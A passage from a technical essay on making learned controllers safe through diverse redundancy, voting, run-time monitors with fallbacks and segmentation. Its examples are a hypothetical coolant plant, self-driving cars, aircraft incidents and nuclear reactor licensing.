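The comparisons of classifiers and language models can't test the last two choices in the order, because every model received the same photographs or questions. The argument for different sensors comes from physics. In the coolant plant, an electrical thermometer inside the vessel and an infrared sensor outside both measure temperature, but interference on a cable disturbs only the thermometer, and dirt on a window disturbs only the infrared sensor. Both would still miss a burst that starts in a part of the vessel neither covers.

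Measuring another quantity, such as the pressure above the liquid, could detect that burst through a different physical effect. The owner then has to install and calibrate new instruments and collect training data that include the new signal. Both networks still depend on the same requirement and pumps. If both are trained in the same simulator, a mistake in its reaction chemistry may distort both the simulated temperature and pressure.

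*True Redundancy*, from the Israeli company Mobileye, applies this idea by describing one subsystem that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each subsystem detects all the relevant objects and builds its own model of the surroundings. Many other designs merge the raw sensor data first, so the sensors complement each other but neither type can support driving by itself.

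Mobileye reasons that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. It concludes that validating a subsystem takes only tens of thousands of hours of data, instead of hundreds of millions for a merged design. For comparison, Mobileye estimates in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* (Edge AI and Vision Alliance) that human drivers in the US have one injury accident about every 50,000 hours.

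If each subsystem misses a critical object once in 10,000 hours and the misses are independent, the probability that both miss one in a given hour is about 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours. This slightly overstates the risk, because an accident requires both to miss the same object at the same moment.

But the general rule is P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar and lidar miss, given that the camera misses). If the second subsystem also misses one in 100 of the objects that the camera misses, the joint rate is one in a million hours, a hundred times worse than claimed. Separate tests of the two subsystems would give the same results whether or not their misses were independent. The saving in test data therefore depends entirely on assuming independence. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for diverse programs.

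Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* quotes the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, comparing its design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison is fair for software faults, but both phones lose their connection if they share a mobile network that fails. Similarly, two perception subsystems might share a definition of what counts as an obstacle, labels from the same contractor, or the vehicle's clock and power supply. Heavy snow can also affect cameras and lidar together.

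Different physical principles are a better reason to expect separate failures than different random seeds or architectures, and Mobileye's design is probably much safer than two copies of one subsystem. But that does not justify multiplying the two subsystems' failure probabilities. The True Redundancy page specifies how much validation data each approach needs, but gives no count of objects that both subsystems missed. The relevant test would be to take every object the camera subsystem missed, on the road or in deliberately difficult trials, and count how many the radar and lidar subsystem also missed.

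### Inputs that an attacker crafts

All the rates so far apply only to demands that arise in normal operation. An attacker can instead search for an input that makes a network fail. A small change, such as a pattern on a road sign that a person would hardly notice, is often enough to change the network's output from right to wrong.

An attacker doesn't always need access to the controller's own network. An input crafted to fool one model often fools another, because models that learn the same task from similar data rely on many of the same patterns. Some of these patterns predict the right answer in the training data but mean nothing to a person. A change that imitates or hides such a pattern can mislead every network that relies on it, including networks with different architectures or random seeds. The attack doesn't always transfer, and it should transfer less often between networks that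 learned from different data or use different signals.

A crafted input can make channels fail together even if they rarely do so by accident. Suppose the defect sets of two coolant networks overlap on only 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ of normal demands. An attacker who finds an input in the overlap, and can feed it to the sensors, can make both networks fail at will. Neither a low joint failure rate nor a large random test protects against this. Security testers need to craft inputs against each channel and record how often the other channels fail on them.

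An attack is harder when the two subsystems measure different physical quantities, because the attacker must falsify both signals consistently. A sticker that hides a vehicle from a camera will not normally hide it from radar. But if both subsystems accept updates through one channel, an attacker who controls that channel can attack both without deceiving their sensors.

### How many demands a test needs

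The chance of seeing at least one joint failure in n independent demands is 1 − (1 − J)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − J) ≈ 3 / J

The table applies this to the pairs of coolant networks from the earlier calculations.

| Coolant pair | J | Demands for a 95% chance of one joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks from one method | 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 |
| Independent failures | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 2.5 million |
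| Two methods with no shared hard demands | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 14 million |

By the earlier calculation for failure-free tests, 30,000 representative demands without a joint failure give 95% confidence that J is below about 10⁻⁴.

If the coolant networks failed independently, the chance of any joint failure in 30,000 demands would be only about 4%, so even one is fairly strong evidence of dependence. But one joint failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, J, with a 95% confidence interval from about a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times it. To reduce the standard error to about 10% of the estimate, engineers need roughly 100 joint failures, which takes a million demands at a rate of 10⁻⁴.

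These numbers apply if demands are independent and occur in the same mix as in operation, and if a whole burst of heat counts as one demand. The 82 image networks and the 349 language models were each tested on thousands of questions, which was enough to measure error rates of tens of per cent but would not be enough to measure the lower error rate of a good controller.

Engineers can save most of this effort if they know which demands are hard. In the coolant example, two networks from one method fail together on 1% of the hard bursts, so engineers need about 300 hard bursts, instead of 30,000 ordinary demands, for a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure. They then multiply the joint failure rate on hard bursts by the share of such bursts in operation, which they have to estimate from plant records. They still need a large sample of ordinary demands to catch any class of hard bursts that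 nobody thought to include in the test.

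## Combining channels by voting, monitoring and fallback

When one channel of a redundant controller fails, the effect on the plant depends on how engineers combine the channels' commands. In voting, several similar channels do the same job and a voter compares their commands. In monitoring, a simpler, different component checks the main controller and can switch to a fallback, either a simpler controller or a safe state. Some systems use both a vote and a backup. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes how the Space Shuttle ran four computers in step, which could vote out one that disagreed, while a fifth, independent computer stood by.

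### Voting on commands

A voter can decide a yes-or-no command, such as shutting down a reactor, by counting votes. For a numerical output such as coolant flow, three channels with their own sensors almost never produce exactly the same number, so the voter needs a rule for choosing a value and a tolerance for deciding that a channel has failed.

Suppose a burst of heat in the coolant plant requires a flow of at least 65 litres per second. Two healthy channels command 70 and 74, and a faulty one commands 5. The mean is about 50, which is too low, but the median is 70. The median of three commands is safe whenever two of them are safe, provided the safe commands form one unbroken range.

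Steering often breaks that condition. If an obstacle is in the middle of the road, one channel may steer 20 degrees left and another 20 degrees right. Both commands are safe, but their average is zero, which steers straight into the obstacle. If a third channel has missed the obstacle and steers straight ahead, the median is also zero, so the voter picks the only unsafe command even though two of the three channels are working properly.

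Voting separately on each part of a command can also go wrong. If the coolant networks vote on each pump individually, one may vote to turn on pumps 1 to 4, another pumps 5 to 8 and the third pumps 9 to 12. Any of these plans might cool the vessel, but each pump gets only one vote out of three, so all 12 stay off.

Engineers can avoid such mixtures by voting on whole plans. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a small set of actions, or having one module propose an action that the others accept or reject. The second method suits controllers better, because two channels can both accept a plan as safe even if they would have produced different plans. But a network trained to steer can't necessarily judge another controller's steering, so this method usually requires an additional component. The system also has to keep to the chosen plan for the whole manoeuvre, or the car may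 start to pass on the left and then swing right.

The proposal builds on Byzantine fault tolerance, which deals with computer networks where some members may send false or contradictory messages. A network needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so four modules can tolerate one faulty module. The guarantee no longer holds if two of the four share a defect.

Another weakness of their driving example is that it assumes the majority is right. Four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The fifth is mistaken, so the car is right to drive on. But if the other four had all learned from images without anyone in a pale raincoat, the fifth might be the only one to recognise a pedestrian wearing one, and the vote would still overrule it. Designers can let any single module trigger the brakes, but the car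 would then brake for the false alarms of all five.

### Correct programs that disagree

Channels can disagree even if none has a defect. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when programs make decisions by comparing finite-precision numbers, nobody can guarantee that they will decide alike. Suppose two correct programs start emergency cooling at 120°C. Because they do their arithmetic in different orders, one calculates 119.9998°C and the other 120.0003°C, so only the second starts cooling.

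A tolerance only changes which values cause disagreement. If both programs round to the nearest tenth of a degree, they agree in this case, but they disagree if they calculate 119.9499°C and 119.9501°C. A third program can settle a single disagreement by majority. After several such decisions in a row, however, three correct programs may have taken three different paths, leaving the voter without a majority. Programs that store their decisions can also continue to disagree after their readings agree again. The same can happen to trained networks with internal memory, and their differences will usually be much larger than rounding errors.

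Designers therefore have to allow some disagreement. The flight computers in the AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter, ran unsynchronised. The designers let one computer's command drive the control surfaces and set the threshold for declaring a failure at 15%. A tolerance this wide can hide a real error, but narrowing it can shut down healthy computers.

In June 2020 all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the pilots braked manually, stopping about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Each computer has one half that calculates commands and another that checks them. Taiwanese investigators found that the halves were slightly out of sync, so their rudder commands differed by more than the permitted amount. The software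 had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without such an event.

Airbus also installs secondary computers with different hardware and software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that Airbus flight control systems had gained very extensive operating experience with apparently no critical failure where the company had used diversity. It contrasts this with a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which A330 software that had no diverse backup mishandled false spikes in a sensor reading.

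With only two channels, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. Bloomfield and colleagues had this problem on their self-driving golf cart, which measured distance with both a stereo camera and lidar. They trusted the lidar and used the camera to check it, which is a simple form of monitoring.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Monitoring doesn't require two controllers to produce similar commands. In the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant. In each cycle, a monitor checks whether the plant would remain recoverable under the next command. If it wouldn't, the monitor gives control to a simple fallback. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance.

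The monitor has to work with a smaller region than the set of safe states. Let S be all the states that meet the safety requirement, and let R be the states from which the fallback can keep the plant inside S from then on. If the coolant vessel has a limit of 150°C and has reached 149°C with the temperature rising fast, it is still in S but no longer in R. The switching condition is therefore:

Accept a command only if every state the plant could reach before the next chance to switch lies in R.

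If the plant starts in R, every accepted command keeps it there. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state in R and can keep the plant safe. This argument holds whatever the learned controller commands, even after retraining, but it depends on the sensors, the plant model used to calculate R, the monitor and the fallback.

Suppose the coolant plant's fallback drives all 12 pumps to full flow, and the fastest burst heats the vessel by 2°C per second. The worn pumps need 9 seconds to reach full flow. If we cautiously ignore any cooling before then, the vessel can warm by another 18°C. The monitor checks once a second, so the vessel can warm by 2°C between checks, and the sensor may read 1°C too low. The monitor must therefore switch at a reading of 150 − 18 − 2 − 1 = 129°C.

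If the monitor's designer took the 4-second pump time from the owner's faulty simulator, the monitor would switch at 139°C as designed, but the vessel could still reach 160°C in the fastest burst. A monitor with no trained parts can therefore share a defect with the network it checks.

A low switching point also limits what the network can do. If the plant normally runs at 125°C, even a small disturbance will trigger the fallback. The fallback needs checking too, because full flow of very cold coolant could crack the vessel.

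Unlike a chemical plant, which may be able to stop safely, an aircraft needs a backup that can keep it flying. *AFTI/F-16 flight test results and lessons* describes the resulting trade-off between a simple backup and a capable one. Because that fighter had limited stability, its control system also had to keep it within safe flight limits during the switch to the backup. Human operators can also serve as a fallback, but *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, warns that they may stop watching a system that usually works and so no longer be an effective backup.

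The regulators' paper also recommends considering very simple technology alongside the AI component, such as a conventional system that limits the component's outputs. A fixed limit works if the same range of commands is always safe. It can't protect the coolant plant by itself, because a flow that is enough on a calm day is too low during a burst.

### Monitors in tests

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports tests of a shield, a monitor that modifies or replaces individual commands. There were four control tasks with three obstacles each, and each combination of task and obstacle was run 200 times. The shield intervened an average of 1.2 to 28.9 times per run, depending on the combination. With the shield, all runs succeeded in ten of the twelve combinations, and 97% and 99% succeeded in the other two. The paper's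 own method, which repairs the mathematical certificate of the controller's safety, succeeded in every run and took less computing time in every combination. In one combination, it took 96 seconds for the 200 runs, compared with 573 for the shield.

The number of interventions does not show how many were necessary. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. If a monitor catches 95% of the coolant network's 1,100 failures per million demands, the safety gain is 1,045 prevented failures and the residual hazard is the remaining 55. The availability cost is the production lost when the fallback takes over needlessly. All three are necessary because a monitor that rejects every input makes a network safe but its performance poor, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled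 Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out.

Cars can also combine a learned driving system with a conventional safety system, as Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA does. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a smaller version on their golf cart, where a trained network recognised objects and a lidar-based safety monitor could override it if an obstacle came too close. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot, and the cart stopped later than it should have, judging by its lidar records.

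The cart also braked when it didn't need to, because inconsistent distance measurements sometimes made an obstacle at a safe distance seem too close. A single brake signal always brought it to a complete stop. Neither the blind-spot problem nor the forced stops had appeared in the team's purely virtual tests. The team proposed reacting only after several consecutive brake signals. This would filter out isolated errors but delay braking, and at 20 km/h a half-second delay adds nearly 3 metres to the stopping distance.

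Engineers can also train the monitor, which may be the only option if nobody can specify what a dangerous camera image looks like. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a trained monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it checks and predicts how risky that component's output is. But fog or a dirty lens can mislead both the monitor and the component, and their training data may have the same gaps. A trained monitor also lacks the simplicity that makes a stronger safety argument possible.

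### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby developed that argument for systems in which either of two channels can bring the plant to a safe state. They developed it from work on the Sizewell B reactor, whose primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. The builders of that system had to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might believe that it has no design defects.

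Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. For the simple channel, B, let p_B be the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one defect that could cause a critical failure. The system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, that never happens. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. So the system fails at most as often as A fails while B is imperfect:

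P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary diverse channels is wrong because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. Multiplying A's failure rate by p_B is valid here because p_B is the probability that B has a defect, not a failure rate. Whether B has a defect doesn't depend on the demand, so a failure of A on a hard demand gives no information about it.

This reasoning treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirement, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if such a cause exists:

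P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They consider C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system, which gives a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. For the coolant network, p_A = 1.1 × 10⁻³ gives 21 failures per million demands, compared with 100 for a pair of networks trained by one method. Reducing p_B to 10⁻⁴ lowers the 21 only to about 10, because C alone contributes 10. UK nuclear assessors have a recommended lower limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability that can be claimed for common-cause failures, so better evidence about B soon stops helping.

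The evidence for a small p_B is a very simple design, mathematical proof and failure-free tests. If the channel fails even once in final testing, the claim no longer holds and the channel must be replaced. Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience of estimating such probabilities, so 10⁻² is a judgement rather than a measurement.

A later paper, *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013), drops the argument's assumption that beliefs about the channels are independent. If an assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is, the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Another, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues), extends the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that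 may fail, but extremely rarely.

A neural network could serve as channel A but is poorly suited to channel B. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* considers a network unlikely to be perfect because attackers can make it fail in so many ways. The estimate of p_A is also disputable, since the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators state that there is currently no method for quantifying an AI component's failure probability. Failure-free tests could still support a claim that p_A is near 10⁻³, but only if the network does not change afterwards.

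### Checking the right property

Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to aircraft subsystems in which a monitor can only raise an alarm and another system has to respond. The rate of undetected failures is then at most M + F × p_B, where F is the controller's failure rate and M covers failures of anything the monitor shares with the controller, such as a sensor. Aircraft guidelines already allow a similar trade, in which a subsystem can meet the highest assurance level, A, with a level C controller if its monitor is at level A.

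A monitor's benefit depends on what it checks and where its alarm goes. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The two researchers would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have triggered an alarm much earlier.

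In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. Its monitor was designed to treat roll rates that high as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Proving that the monitor had no defects would not have helped, because it worked as specified and a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a faulty connection.

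### How retraining changes a monitor's value

Engineers often estimate a system's failure rate by measuring the monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident, and multiplying the share it misses by the controller's failure rate. The coolant network has 1.1 × 10⁻³ failures per demand, so 95% coverage gives a system failure rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. If retraining halves the network's failures but the monitor catches only 60% of those that remain, the system fails on 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, four times as often as before.

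Coverage can fall without making the plant less safe. Per million demands, the original network has 1,045 failures that the monitor catches and 55 that it misses. If retraining removed 550 of the caught failures and changed nothing else, coverage would fall to 90%, but the same 55 accidents would remain. For accidents to rise to 220, retraining must also have created new failures that the monitor misses.

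Retraining does create new failures. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to classify computer traffic as clean or an attack, then retrained it with twice as much data. Accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but nearly half of the retrained network's errors (784 of about 1,700) were on cases that the original network had classified correctly.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured the effect on a complete simulated car. They saved a driving network at five stages of its training and ran each version on 2,400 test trips. The monitor, a conventional program that stayed the same throughout, used lidar to estimate the distance and speed of obstacles and could apply the emergency brakes. They first recorded each trip without the monitor. If the trip ended in a crash, they replayed it and let the monitor brake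 during the last two seconds.

The table compares the second training stage with the fifth, which was the safest network when it drove without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
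| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice the pedestrians and vehicles | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The later network alone was safer in all four conditions, but the car with the monitor was less safe. An engineer who reused the coverage measured at the second stage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre at the fifth, but the actual average was 0.174. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be chance, and the car as a whole became safer between the first stage and the fifth. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can happen. The results do not show how common it is, because they come from one sequence of training and a car that crashed every few kilometres.

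The common practice of retraining a controller on situations that its monitor flags as dangerous calls for caution. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends storing these situations for retraining and expects this to make the system safer in the long run. But retraining removes failures that the monitor can already detect, which makes the network better and the monitor less useful. The failures that the monitor misses never enter the new training data. Terrosi and colleagues suggest studying whether training on the monitor's alerts makes its loss of coverage worse.

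Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem because it gives an imperfect monitor no credit for the failures it catches. If p_B stays the same, halving p_A halves the product p_A × p_B, whatever kinds of failure remain. But the bound applies only if the monitor is probably perfect and checks the right property. A lidar monitor that prevents 54% to 76% of crashes is far from perfect, so engineers have to test it together with the controller after every retraining, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend. Engineers should also rerun the situations that the old network handled correctly, since the new one may fail in some of them.

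### False trips

A monitor can also take control when nothing is wrong. If this happens once per 1,000 hours at each of the 200 coolant plants, the fleet has about 1,750 false trips a year, or nearly five a day. If each plant has five bursts of heat a year, about 1.1 vessels would overheat annually with the network alone, and a monitor with 95% coverage would prevent nearly all of those accidents. The owner accepts about 1,700 false trips for each accident prevented.

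Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false trip does. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it does, then add the results. On the A340, a false fuel alarm would only have sent the pilots to their checklists, whereas a false trip on the A300 blanked the displays when the pilots badly needed them. In the coolant plant, every trip changes the flow suddenly and requires a restart. If one trip in 1,700 led to an accident as serious as overheating, the monitor would cause as many accidents as it prevents.

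The simulated car's monitor had a far higher false alarm rate. It raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps without danger, and the simulation ran at ten steps a second, which works out to one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Terrosi and colleagues did not let these alarms apply the brakes, so their crash figures leave out any accidents that needless braking would have caused, such as rear-end collisions.

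Engineers can reduce false trips by requiring two of three monitors to agree. This works well against random noise in a single sensor but does not help if all three monitors use the same unsuitable threshold, as three copies of the A300's monitor would have.

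## Segmentation: limiting how much one defect can reach

A wrong command sometimes gets past votes and monitors, and segmentation limits how much equipment it can reach. Engineers can divide a plant's functions among separate processors, build a learned system from modules that affect each other only within limits, or run different model versions in different parts of a fleet.

Older plants already had much of this separation because each function had its own instruments and relays. The NRC warns that digital upgrades can connect functions that used to sit in separate equipment. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the Operation of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2011) describes an example at a plant in Tennessee. The first reactor uses analogue instruments and relays for the interlocks on certain pressure relief valves. The second uses software in a distributed control system (a network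 of processors that runs much of the plant), and its rod control runs on the same make of equipment. A learned controller can connect functions even more closely, by using one set of fitted numbers to control all of them.

### Drawing the boundaries

Engineers start by listing the combinations of lost and spurious actions that the plant can't tolerate. For the coolant plant, the list might be:

- more than four of the 12 pumps deliver too little flow during a burst of heat
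- more than eight pumps jump to full flow while the coolant is very cold, which could crack the vessel
- the valve that feeds in raw material opens fully while two or more pumps stop

The last entry mixes a spurious action with a loss, and a list that treats the two separately would miss it.

Engineers then assign the functions to segments. No segment may control every function in any combination on the list. Here, a processor can command at most four pumps, or at most one if it also commands the feed valve. Four processors with three pumps each and a fifth for the valve would satisfy the rule.

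The last step is to remove anything that reconnects the segments. The NRC's examples of shared resources include networks, controllers, power supplies and operator stations that serve several functions. For each shared resource in the inventory, engineers can list the equipment that depends on it and apply the same rule. One power supply for two of the pump processors breaks this rule, because losing it stops six pumps. A computer on which two segments share memory also breaks it if one program can overwrite the other's data, as does a maintenance laptop that loads settings into all five processors. Cutting connections also matters for regulatory review, because NRC reviewers expect an assessment of connected systems to use the methods appropriate to the most safety-significant one.

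An AI system can affect a protection system through the plant itself, even with no cable between them. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should.

### Segmentation in reactor licensing

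NuScale, a US developer of small reactors, describes this kind of segmentation in its application for the US460 design. Module control systems run each reactor's own equipment, and a plant control system runs the equipment the reactors share.

NuScale divides these systems by major control function only where analysis shows a need. Its engineers postulate a common-cause failure and examine the result. If the plant can reasonably cope, they do not require segmentation. If malfunctions or spurious actions would be a problem, they put the major functions in separate controller groups so that a failure in one group does not cause an undesirable condition in another. They considered, for example, control rods withdrawing at full speed while the reactor coolant was diluted at the maximum rate, both of which raise reactor power. They judged it unlikely that a common-cause failure would make different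 functions fail in the worst possible way at the same time.

The rule is stricter for the separate protection system, which shuts the reactor down. Each protective function has its own module, and a module may take input from several process sensors only if they all serve the same function.

Two barriers limit what the control systems can do to safety equipment. An operator must turn an enabling switch before they can command it, and priority logic blocks their commands during a protective action. NuScale concludes that no common-cause failure of the module control system can send a spurious signal to safety equipment. This is convincing while the switch is off, but when it is on and no protective action is under way, neither barrier would stop a wrong command. A subsequent protective action would still override that command.

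NuScale's argument that a total failure of the control systems is unlikely is weaker. It cites redundant power supplies, controllers, signals, servers and networks, but redundancy does little against a defect in software that all the controllers run. The module control networks are independent of each other, but NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls*, the staff's review of a 2025 revision of the application, describes one distributed control platform for all the non-safety control systems. The better defence is the protection system, which comes from a different vendor and uses a different type of hardware.

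The reviewers confirmed that NuScale's architecture description includes the relevant control systems, their connections and the barriers between them. The description gives the reviewers the information they need to look for paths between segments, but confirming its contents does not show that the controller groups are small enough.

The segmentation analysis for the distributed control system at Watts Bar's second reactor was 59 pages long, according to a document list from NRC (2010). The staff accepted the control system the following year. They concluded that the plant's accident analyses already covered the possible rod control failures, partly for physical reasons. If a fault sent current to two groups of rods from one power cabinet at once, the groups would split the current, and the drives don't work on half current. A failed speed controller could drive the rods at no more than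 77 steps a minute, compared with a design limit of 72, because faster commands stop the rods. Equipment outside the distributed control system can still cut the power and let all the rods fall into the core.

A simultaneous failure of the speed controller and the clock circuits could exceed 77 steps, but the evaluation treats this as not credible. That is reasonable only if the two share no design defect.

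The regulatory basis for such analyses is disputed. Burzynski objected in *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-00350* that a draft of the NRC's guidance had no clear and coherent basis for its treatment of spurious operation in non-safety equipment, and that it ignored the NRC's other guidance on the subject, including a document that NuScale cites for its segmentation. Even if the regulator cannot require these analyses, owners have their own reasons to do them, since ordinary control equipment can also start an accident.

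### Dividing the 12 pumps

The coolant plant can get through a burst of heat with any eight of its 12 pumps. If the pumps are divided into four segments of three, a burnt-out board or a locked-up network disables three pumps. That leaves nine, so one more can be under repair.

Segmentation limits the damage only while the fault stays in one segment. If all four processors run the same network and read the same flow meter, the plant can lose all 12 pumps because of one false reading, even if the processors and power supplies are separate. The table shows how the result changes with separate sensors and with networks whose defects don't overlap.

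| Networks | Sensors | Pumps lost to one bad reading | Pumps lost to a burst inside one network's defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Shared | 12 | 12 |
| Identical | Separate for each segment | 3 | 12 |
| Different | Shared | up to 12 | 3 |
| Different | Separate for each segment | 3 | 3 |

Segmentation therefore needs diversity when one trigger can reach more segments than the plant can tolerate losing and those segments share a defect. The grouping rule also determines how many designs the owner needs, because no design may control more than four pumps. Four segments of three pumps need four different networks, since two segments with the same network would put six pumps at risk. Three networks are enough for three segments of four pumps, or for six segments of two if each network controls two segments.

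Different networks can still fail on the same burst. In the next table, each segment has its own network, with the failure rates given earlier for the coolant networks, and all the pumps in a failed segment count as lost. The last three columns show plant failures per million demands.

| Segments | The plant fails if | Identical networks | Separately trained, one method | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
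| Three of four pumps | two segments fail | 1,100 | 280 | 3.6 |
| Four of three pumps | two segments fail | 1,100 | 520 | 7.2 |
| Six of two pumps | three segments fail | 1,100 | 160 | 0.03 |

One network controlling all 12 pumps would also fail 1,100 times per million, so four separately trained networks only halve the risk. Three segments are safer than four because the plant survives the loss of one segment in either case, and three segments contain only three pairs that can fail together, compared with six pairs among four segments.

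That advantage shrinks or reverses if pumps also break down. If one of the 12 is out of service 10% of the time, the three-segment plant can lose five pumps at once, four to a failed segment and one to a breakdown elsewhere. This raises the rate from 280 to about 460 for networks from one method. If the networks failed independently, the rate would rise from 3.6 to about 220, while the four-segment plant's rate would stay at 7.2.

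### Modules with limits between them

Engineers can also divide the learned system itself. In the coolant plant, one module might estimate how much heat the reaction produces, another might choose the total flow, and four more might each turn a share of that flow into commands for three pumps.

Splitting a controller into a chain of modules doesn't by itself stop a defect from spreading. If the heat estimate is too low, all 12 pumps run too slowly. But engineers can check the values passed between modules, because a heat estimate in kilowatts has known limits, while the numbers inside a large network usually have no physical meaning. Software can also check the input. The fastest burst heats the vessel by 2°C per second, so the software can reject a temperature reading that jumps by 10°C in a second, but it would accept readings from a sensor that drifts by 10°C over an hour.

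Limits on outputs protect more, because they apply whatever went wrong earlier in the chain. The 77-step limit at Watts Bar is one. In the coolant plant, simple conventional controllers, one for each segment, could run the pumps at full flow during a burst, while a network trained on the whole plant may only trim their commands to save electricity. Let b be the largest fraction it may cut. If the network is wrong everywhere, the remaining flow equals that of 12(1 − b) pumps. The plant needs eight, so b can be as high as one third. To survive the loss of one segment at the same time, it needs

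9(1 − b) ≥ 8

so b can be at most one ninth, or about 11%.

Within that limit, the owner can use one network for all 12 pumps without a diverse partner, because even its worst output can't overheat the vessel. The safety argument then depends on the simple controllers. If all four are copies of one design, a shared defect can still stop cooling across the whole plant.

### What a network loses when engineers split it

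A network trained on the whole plant can coordinate all the pumps and may therefore perform better. Splitting the network can lose some of this advantage, and how much depends partly on how engineers train the pieces.

Suppose each extra litre per second cools the vessel 1°C by the next control step, and the vessel is 2°C too warm. A whole-plant network adds 2 litres per second, which corrects the error. Suppose instead that engineers train four networks separately, each in a simulator where the other nine pumps hold steady. Each network learns to make the whole correction alone, so together they add 8 litres per second and leave the vessel 6°C too cold. The swings then grow until the pumps reach their limits.

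Training each network to make a quarter of the correction avoids this. If one segment stops responding, the other three make three quarters of the correction at each step, and the error falls from 2°C to 0.5°C and then to about 0.1°C. In this simple case, splitting the controller does not reduce performance in normal operation and reduces it only slightly after a failure.

Segmentation degrades control more if the segments lack information about each other. When three pumps stop, a network that receives data from every pump can immediately raise the output of the other nine by a third, while separate networks may respond only when the vessel warms up. Engineers can send each segment the other pumps' speeds, but a wrong speed could then cause errors in several segments at once. A one-way signal with a fixed range is safer than shared memory, and each segment should be able to work without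 the signal.

Training the four networks together may restore the coordination, but each then learns to rely on the other three. Some training runs should therefore include a segment that is dead or stuck at full flow. Joint training also gives the networks a common simulator and reward, so better coordination may come with more shared defects.

Engineers can measure how much performance segmentation loses by running three arrangements on the same bursts: one whole-plant network, four networks that receive readings from every sensor but command three pumps each, and four that receive readings only from their own sensors. Comparing the first two arrangements shows the loss from dividing the commands, and comparing the last two shows the loss from dividing the information. The tests should also include a failed segment and a defect that affects the whole undivided network, because segmentation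 is meant to limit the effect of faults, and average performance in a healthy plant will tend to favour the undivided network.

### San Francisco, December 2025

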